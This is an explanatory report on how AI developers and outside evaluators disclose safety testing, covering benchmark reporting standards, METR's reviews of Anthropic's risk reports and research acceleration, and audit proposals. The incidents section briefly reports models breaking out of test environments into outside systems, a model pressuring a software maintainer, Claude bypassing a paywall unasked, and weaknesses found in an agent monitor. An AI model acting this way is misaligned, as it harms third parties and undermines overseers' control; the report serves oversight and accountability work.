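A report should also print one question from each test with a sample answer, blacking out any dangerous parts. This is most clearly needed when the test is private. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for planning, or whether a good answer was a summary or a detailed procedure.

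One criterion for reporting how a test was constructed and scored covers the answer format and any departure from the method the test's designers recommend, so that readers don't mistake an easy version of a test for a hard one. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which models must find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, in which a model must pick every correct choice, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

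Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that o3 was no better at this work than its predecessor. Few readers would have known that the format could hide the improvement. OpenAI was hardly concealing it, since the company had disclosed the format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

Other criteria in this group cover the graders. Many tests with open-ended answers now use an AI model as the grader, which may give higher grades to answers from its own model family. McCaslin and colleagues therefore require developers to report which model did the grading and whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automatic grader.

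### Scores, baselines and chance

Suppose that a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, that human experts average 65%, and that the company concludes the model is below expert level. The 100 questions are only a sample of those that could test the same skill, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary:

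√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 50% to 70%. This range includes the experts' 65%, so the result doesn't show that the model is below expert level. If both scores stayed the same, the test would need about 370 questions for the interval to exclude 65%. On a test with only 33 questions, a score of 60% would have an interval from about 43% to 77%.

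The experts' average is uncertain too. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. With an interval that wide, a five-point gap between the model and the experts would not be convincing, however many extra questions the model answered.

One of the criteria on model performance requires a measure of uncertainty and the number of times the testers ran the test. Without these, readers may mistake a small gap between scores for a real difference. It also helps to know which sources of uncertainty the measure covers. Running the same 100 questions ten times averages out much of the random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions are on the test.

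When the government testers CAISI and the UK AISI estimated the cyber capability of the Chinese model Kimi K3, they gave it a wider confidence interval than other models and explained why. The estimate came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, all about exploiting software flaws, while the estimates for other models drew on more tasks and more kinds of work.

McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful numbers in most cases, because an average alone may not show that a usually unhelpful model occasionally gives a dangerous answer.

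The baseline criteria cover how a model is compared with human experts. A report should give the experts' scores, qualifications, time limit and resources. If the experts were rushed or poorly motivated, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. Without a human baseline, a company may compare its new model only with its previous one. Each model can then look like a modest improvement, even after the company's models have passed expert level.

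Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, so readers could see only that it was somewhat better than those models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, which gave the model an advantage.

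### Weak elicitation and active safeguards

Test scores depend partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. If testers make little effort, the score may be well below what a determined user could get the model to do. A confidence interval doesn't account for this shortfall because it covers only chance variation.

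McCaslin and colleagues use invented figures to illustrate how much test conditions can change a model's score. Their example model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, and 63.7% when it has extra supporting software and more computing resources and is scored on the best of five attempts. The experts in the example average 62%, so the same model could be reported as below or above expert level. The higher figure may overstate what a would-be attacker could achieve, because the testers choose the best attempt by scoring all five, which an attacker without the answers could not do.

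Safeguards can also lower a score. In the example with 100 questions, suppose the model refused 15, which the testers marked as wrong, and answered 60 of the remaining 85 correctly, or about 71%. If it would have done equally well on the refused questions, its score without safeguards would be about 6 points above the experts' average instead of 5 below. A longer test would not correct this, because it would only narrow the interval around the wrong score.

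Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 risked crediting it with answers from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards either refused a flagged prompt or passed it to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, some testers used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which recorded the switch in a separate log entry. Anyone who did not check the log could have missed it.

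STREAM's elicitation criteria require a report to state which version of the model the company tested, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get the best performance. For full credit on how testers sought the best performance, a company must describe its prompts in detail and give its limits on time and computing, its settings, and the data used in any fine-tuning. Writing only "We used custom fine-tuning" would not be enough, because readers couldn't judge how good the fine-tuning was.

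Switching off a model's safeguards doesn't always raise its score. McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests in an OpenAI report where the version with safeguards did better, possibly because the training that removed the other version's refusals also damaged its abilities. They recommend testing both versions.

### From a score to a conclusion

The interpretation criteria apply to the whole set of tests. A company should explain how the results led to its conclusion, describe any serious disagreement among those who interpreted them, and say how long staff had to consider the results before release. It should also predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find new ways to use it. If a model is just below a threshold, the forecast gives others time to prepare.

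The most demanding criterion requires the company to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body. In one invented example, the company decides beforehand that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill in solving laboratory problems, and that anything higher would call for more testing. A company that sets no such limit can decide after a high score that the test was never very important.

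Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report gave thresholds for individual tests. According to Reed and colleagues, the report would have been clearer if it had also explained how results from several tests would combine to change the conclusion. Anthropic's later policy makes such an explanation harder to give. In *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, hugobowne writes that the policy shifted in February 2026 from results that rule a capability in or out to an overall assessment of risk.

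That shift is reasonable because no single test can show whether a model could help build a weapon. But an overall judgement is also easier to adjust after the results are in. Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise: a company publishes in advance what kind of evidence would probably raise its estimate of the risk, but can still change its mind if it explains why.

### How published reports compare with the standard

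Reed and two colleagues had all helped write STREAM, and they applied it to three reports from spring 2025. They chose some of the most detailed reports available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting at that time look better than it was. For most tests, two of them graded separately, and then all three settled the differences. They also invited each company's safety team to object.

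| Report | STREAM criteria met, at least in part | Human scores on the virology test | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | No | Yes |

Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were met by at least one report, eight of them in full and eight only in part. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had already published without apparent harm. For example, Google could have added human scores, and the other two developers could have added confidence intervals.

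No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included an example question, fully described how testers elicited the model's capabilities, or specified what would have overturned its conclusion. The last omission is the hardest to excuse on security grounds, because a company can usually state a threshold without revealing anything about weapons.

These grades are now old. The companies wrote all three reports before STREAM existed, and they have since released several generations of models. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

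The biology exercise in the Mythos 5.2 card is a useful case from 2026, although it is not a benchmark and STREAM covers only part of what a reader would need to know about it. In the passages thezvi quotes, Anthropic meets the minimum for several STREAM criteria. It gives the main results, states an overall conclusion, offers the graders' time estimates to help interpret the results, and admits weaknesses in the model's work.

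If thezvi is right that the trigger is missing, the criterion on what would have changed the conclusion is not met. The exercise may also understate what people could do with a smoother setup, because teams had significant trouble with the products and tools around the model.

Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. These answers are participants' beliefs rather than measurements. The graders' time estimates are also judgements, and their value depends on who the graders were and how closely they agreed. STREAM has three criteria for human grading that cover these points.

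### Withholding dangerous details

The main objection to fuller reporting is the risk of information hazards. A complete description of a threat might point someone towards a weapon they had not considered, and a detailed account of elicitation might show them how to get more out of a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes a precautionary approach. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological testing recommends three levels of disclosure:

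| Recipients | Information from a test |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, the models tested, an example question, main results, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, ways of enhancing the model |
| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies and others who need it for a decision | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

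Despite this objection, the Forum and STREAM both recommend that companies publish an example question with the dangerous parts removed and include human scores and limitations in the public report. They differ most over details of elicitation, which the Forum would mostly keep within trusted networks. But the brief acknowledges that many experts favour publishing them, and suggests that companies could at least publish the number of hours spent on elicitation.

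How much to publish may also depend on the result. The Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check that claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is a reasonable way to limit hazards, but the public may then learn least about the most dangerous models. Information about whether the safeguards work is more useful at that point.

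STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, answers the objection with third-party attestation. The company leaves the sensitive detail out of its report, gives it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about what it saw. STREAM then counts the detail as disclosed. For example, the body could check the full elicitation method against good practice and say publicly whether it was adequate.

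Private disclosure works well when one competent outsider can settle the matter, because the public then gets the answer it needs without the hazardous detail. A biologist can read a private test question and confirm that the redacted version gives a fair idea of its difficulty. An institute that received a threshold before testing can confirm that the company did not change it later.

Sending details to an outside reviewer instead of publishing them works less well when the benefit of publication comes from having many readers. One reviewer may miss an error in an answer key that a specialist elsewhere would spot. Companies could also overuse this option, because they decide what is too sensitive to publish, and STREAM allows them to withhold details to protect proprietary methods as well as to avoid danger. A company could keep details from the public merely because they are embarrassing.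 Many of the criteria also cover information that isn't hazardous, such as the number of questions on a test, which wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

The value of an attestation also depends on how much access the outside body had. If it saw only a summary prepared by the company, it can vouch for little more than that summary. It needs the original material, enough time and expertise to examine it, and the freedom to publish an unfavourable conclusion. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes an unfavourable finding. OpenAI gave SecureBio access before release, and SecureBio reported that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models. Readers can learn from that figure without seeing the prompts.

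*Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes a disclosure that would give readers some of the information they need to judge an outside body. An audit card describes who did the evaluation and their expertise, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed the findings. It also covers how the evaluators were selected and paid, and any conflicts of interest. A statement from a respected institute would mean much more if the card showed that the institute had two months with the full results rather than two days with a slide presentation.

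### Other checklists and the limits of reporting

McCaslin and colleagues thought STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. No second version or cyber extension appears to have followed. Several broader proposals cover some of the same ground, though in less detail:

- *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a reporting format for general-purpose models. For each capability test, a developer would give the benchmark, score, metric and prompting setup, along with the languages and types of input tested.
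- *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project despite the similar name, combines results already published in places such as leaderboards, model cards and company blogs into one record. This helps readers compare results and notice gaps, but it can't recover details that no one has published.
- ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government and AI bodies elsewhere, including the EU AI Office, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, its method, the exact system tested and the sources of uncertainty.
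- NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI bodies, has a best-practice document for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, most of them tests of capability.

Two of these proposals address evaluators as well as the companies that write system cards. This is useful because whoever designed or ran a test often knows the most about it. McCaslin and colleagues likewise suggest that an outside evaluator fill in the parts of the STREAM template that it knows best.

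STREAM grades how a company reports a test, so a report on a badly designed test could earn full marks if it described the test clearly enough for readers to see the flaws. A report on an excellent test could also earn low marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

Many of the available biology benchmarks are now so easy that they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, however well a company reports the results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were approaching perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests and had clearly outscored the human experts. A high score also does not prove that a model could guide someone through real laboratory work.

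Human uplift studies, which compare how well people complete a task with and without AI, measure the danger more directly than benchmarks do. STREAM version 1 gives only preliminary advice on reporting these studies, which need details that benchmarks don't. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, and for safety they may have to ask volunteers to make a harmless substitute for a dangerous agent, so they have to explain why the volunteers and the substitute are similar enough to the real thing. A study lasting a few days may also miss what a novice could learn from a model over several months.

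## What companies disclose between releases

Companies also disclose safety information when they are not launching a model. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues for its assessment of how dangerous its models are overall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the company. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also published measurements of how well their models learn during training. These disclosures matter most for models that staff use internally but that may never be released to the public, because these models may have no system card.

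### What Anthropic argues in its risk reports

Anthropic piloted the format in summer 2025 with a report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this conclusion would also apply to future models within a stated scope. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions so that METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

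Anthropic followed with full risk reports in February and August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second is 186 pages long and covers February to July. Anthropic rates the risk from each of four threat models, or ways a catastrophe could happen. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its assessment for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months.

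A third threat model concerns AI that automates research and development. Anthropic kept the rating at "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best tests had become too easy to measure the newest models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems. Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

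thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admitted to having wrongly doubted the value of these documents. Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to, including some alarming mistakes. But thezvi's favourable view depends on the assumption that Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst, and a reader of the public version cannot check that.

### METR's reviews

METR's reviews are the main outside check on these reports. METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are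 hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, but for reasons not in the report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. This had become the main question about Anthropic's models by autumn.

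Anthropic relied on a good deal of evidence that it did not publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, as well as the survey. METR had seen some of this material in other work with Anthropic but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Other reviews did cover redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, after seeing the unredacted text. METR also assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can judge from it whether the published evidence is roughly the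 evidence METR used.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report on different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's feedback. METR saw far more material when it reviewed the section on automated research, but could publish much less of what it saw.

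### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR aimed to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and what might slow it down. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

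The passages of METR's report quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, list what Anthropic provided:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and what the models spent on them
- historical data on the efficiency of training methods and the strength of models at each stage of training
- figures for training compute, staff numbers, code written and spending on AI agents
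- internal surveys, analyses and documents about research that AI had done on its own
- about 15 interviews with important staff, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics

Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. METR considered the two employees who worked most closely with it to be the company's best-informed researchers on the subject. This helped METR greatly, but it also meant that METR learned to interpret the data partly from the people it was assessing.

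*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore analyse the scores Anthropic gave it but not produce its own.

Midway through the work, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check by METR of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. The answer would have been useful to outsiders, because any company can say that safety is a priority, and the division of computing power is one of the few concrete measures of whether it is.

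### What METR found

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

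The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR fitted one growth rate to the scores before October 2025 and another to those since. The second rate was 1.9 times the first (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

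Anthropic's unreleased models changed the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. With only the public models, thezvi notes, someone could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then went back to its old pace. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9, a correction nobody outside the company could have made.

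METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that contribution. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the 80% figure.

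Some of the supporting evidence was weak. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail.

METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Those changes are a good reason to be cautious about the conclusion, and they suggest that a quicker review with less access could easily have gone wrong.

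### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR submitted about 100 pages. It could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The omitted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of improvement in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

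Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

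The information hazard here is that other AI companies would copy Anthropic's methods, rather than that someone would build a weapon. Copying would also hurt Anthropic's business. Because both reasons support the same redactions, an outsider cannot tell how much each one counted. The hazard argument is much stronger for redacting training methods than for redacting a growth rate, because knowing how quickly a competitor is improving doesn't show anyone how to do the same.

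thezvi inferred that the hidden evidence made a stronger case for acceleration than the published part. That may be right, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Readers know that METR found this evidence informative. They don't know how they would have interpreted it themselves.

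METR also depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect what they show it in future. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed all of this itself. It is funded by donations and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, accepts no compensation for its work. This removes the most obvious pressure on METR, but it still needs companies to invite it back.

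### Whether Anthropic had reached its threshold

On the same day, METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for accelerated research and that the public report had understated the acceleration.

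METR could make this criticism because it had read the private version of the report. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. As Brinsa recounts, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

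Anthropic then made two more statements within a week of METR's.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Statement about the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report, public version | Significant, but not yet a factor of 2 |
| 14 August | The same report, private version | Just below 2 as a central estimate, and plausibly above it |
| 5 November | METR's review | Threshold plausibly crossed by the models of 15 July |
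| 5 November | METR's assessment | About twice the earlier rate, as of October |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | Use of the model did not double the pace of progress; central estimate of 1.88 |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended securities filing | Threshold met, because of expected progress |

The estimates are close together, and the uncertainty is far too large to distinguish 1.9 from 2. Anthropic changed how it described a number just under two, and whether it counted progress that it expected but had not yet observed.

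The August wording is harder to defend than the November redactions. Saying that the figure might already exceed two would have told the public that Anthropic might be at one of its own warning thresholds. Risk reports are meant to disclose such information, and this disclosure would not have helped a competitor train a model.

Anthropic made the filing as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and a company can be liable for misleading investors in such a document. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress and the company's position under its scaling policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already interpreted the policy to mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

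### Incidents during testing

A risk report can appear months after the events it describes, but companies sometimes report a serious incident separately and sooner. In the first nine months of 2026, three developers disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine and Business Standard.

| Company | When it disclosed | What it disclosed | Recipient |
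|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before Anthropic, and before 29 September 2026 | Models in cybersecurity tests left isolated environments and reached external systems | The public |
| Anthropic | After OpenAI, and before 29 September 2026 | Claude models reached other organisations' systems without authorisation in four cases | The public |
| Meta | After OpenAI and Anthropic, and before 29 September 2026 | A model reached beyond its test environment | The public |

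Neither account gives the dates when the incidents happened or when the companies noticed them. Without both dates, readers cannot tell whether a company was slow to detect a problem or slow to report it. For example, Anthropic could not disclose the classifier gap in its August report before finding it, so the eleven months reflect its monitoring more than its openness. Legal reporting deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident likewise do not limit how long it takes to detect one.

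Companies can also report an incident but leave out what led to it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A technical account of how a model left its test environment would help other developers fix their own test environments. Knowing whether managers had ignored a warning is more useful for judging the company, but a company has little reason to volunteer that information.

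Outside organisations sometimes add to companies' accounts. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had pressured a real software maintainer during a test by the UK AISI. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. In Bot Mutiny's summary of the case, readers have statements from both the developer and the body that ran the test, although both had reasons to want the harm to be small.

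METR has published a brief independent investigation of how AI agents behaved in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the working system, but METR had not verified this. Publishing the weaknesses is valuable because the safety of internal deployment depends heavily on such monitoring.

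Some incidents happen outside tests, and a company that reported only test incidents would omit them. Bot Mutiny also lists a case, reported by Axios, in which Claude got past a paywall without being asked to and obtained vote totals from the state of Georgia during an internal statistics project. Anthropic confirmed the case and said that Claude had not reached any voter registration system or individual records.

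### Published measurements of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gave a record of its base models' pretraining loss, a measurement that companies had usually kept private. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI measured the loss on code of its own that the models had not seen.

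A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4 and its loss is about 1.39. If it improves to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3 and its loss to about 1.10.

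OpenAI published a series of results over several years, so others could calculate the rate of change. METR did this in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

This is surprising because standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown. Under these laws, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a fixed proportion each time computing power grows by a fixed multiple. If ten times as much computing removes 11% of it, three tenfold increases reduce it from 1.00 to about 0.89, 0.79 and then 0.70, and each drop is smaller than the last. A steady increase in computing therefore cannot explain a sudden speed-up. Better methods, better data or much faster growth in computing could, but we can't tell which from the loss alone.

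OpenAI's figure of seven is a change in how quickly loss, a measure of error, falls. METR's estimate of about two for Anthropic comes mostly from scores on finished tasks, so the figures aren't comparable. A small fall in loss could bring a large gain in ability or hardly any. Outsiders also can't repeat OpenAI's measurement, because it tested the models on private code.

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, as measured by perplexity. Four days later, Anthropic published its own figures in Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He said a limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later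 stage of training in which models learn from scores on their attempts at tasks.

Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to base a limit on perplexity alone, but they are weaker reasons not to publish it. If each major developer published its models' perplexity over time, outsiders could notice a sudden change in pace, even if they could not say exactly what it meant. To allow comparisons between companies, developers would need to measure their models on the same text, and someone would have to keep that text out of the training data.

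The publications are also relevant to the dispute over redaction. Anthropic had shown METR data on the strength of its models in pretraining, but had removed the detailed description of that data. A month later it published loss figures, which may not be the same data. A loss curve reveals less than a list of the improvements behind it, but two competing companies evidently decided they could publish a measure of progress without explaining how they achieved it.

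### The White House Accord

Anthropic chose to invite METR in, and it could set the terms. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, would make outside review a regular part of how six companies work. They committed themselves to four layers of control and audit:

1. Technical and operational controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
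2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on unintended hacking covers the kind of incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed, but the accord does not require them to disclose future incidents. As Business Standard explains, the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could report successful audits after very different examinations. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

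The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Basu describes its message to the industry as "police yourselves". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". According to the text, the measures might eventually become law.

Two months later, on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors a month before anyone settles the minimum that the auditors should check. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, but the December list of companies includes SpaceX instead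 of xAI.

The companies have no duty to publish the auditors' findings, and the accord does not require them to share them with the government either. The public should be able to see by January whether each company has hired an auditor, but it may never learn whether that auditor found the controls adequate.

### How much access an audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with more than 40 authors, including several from METR, proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor was able to examine.

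| Level | What the auditor can examine | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly particular systems, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The most thorough current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
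| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level and subject of the audit, an auditor might need access to a model's internal workings, its training process, staff interviews, and records of how the company makes decisions and allocates computing power. METR had several of these at Anthropic, and its access on the one question of research speed went well beyond what most outside testers get. But it relied on Anthropic's data and did not examine the company's safety practices as a whole. Anthropic also withdrew the check on its allocation of computing power.

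Companies worry that giving auditors deep access will expose their secrets. The paper suggests borrowing methods from other industries, such as letting only part of the audit team see certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse data too sensitive for the auditors to see. This would protect the data, but the auditors would have to be sure that the system was reliable and that the company had not tampered with it.

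Several of the paper's proposals would have affected METR's work. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between an AI company and an audit role would have to wait before starting. The auditor, not the company, could set the criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A separate body would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, so an auditor's reputation would depend less on staying on good terms with the companies it assesses.

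Audits also go out of date, because a company may change a model or its safeguards within days. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired when any of those assumptions no longer holds. Anthropic finished training two more models within about three months of publishing its August risk report. At that pace, an annual audit would mostly describe models that staff had stopped using.

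Anthropic has begun to move towards continuous access. It has announced plans for embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work within the company. Jurkovic and colleagues expect these engagements to have different terms from their own. McCandlish said METR's autumn assessment was separate from this plan but illustrated its value well. If Anthropic keeps an unlimited right to redact, the evaluators may learn much more while the public learns little more from them.

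*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary or redacted version. Under the White House Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the board, with no provision for sharing the report with regulators or the public.

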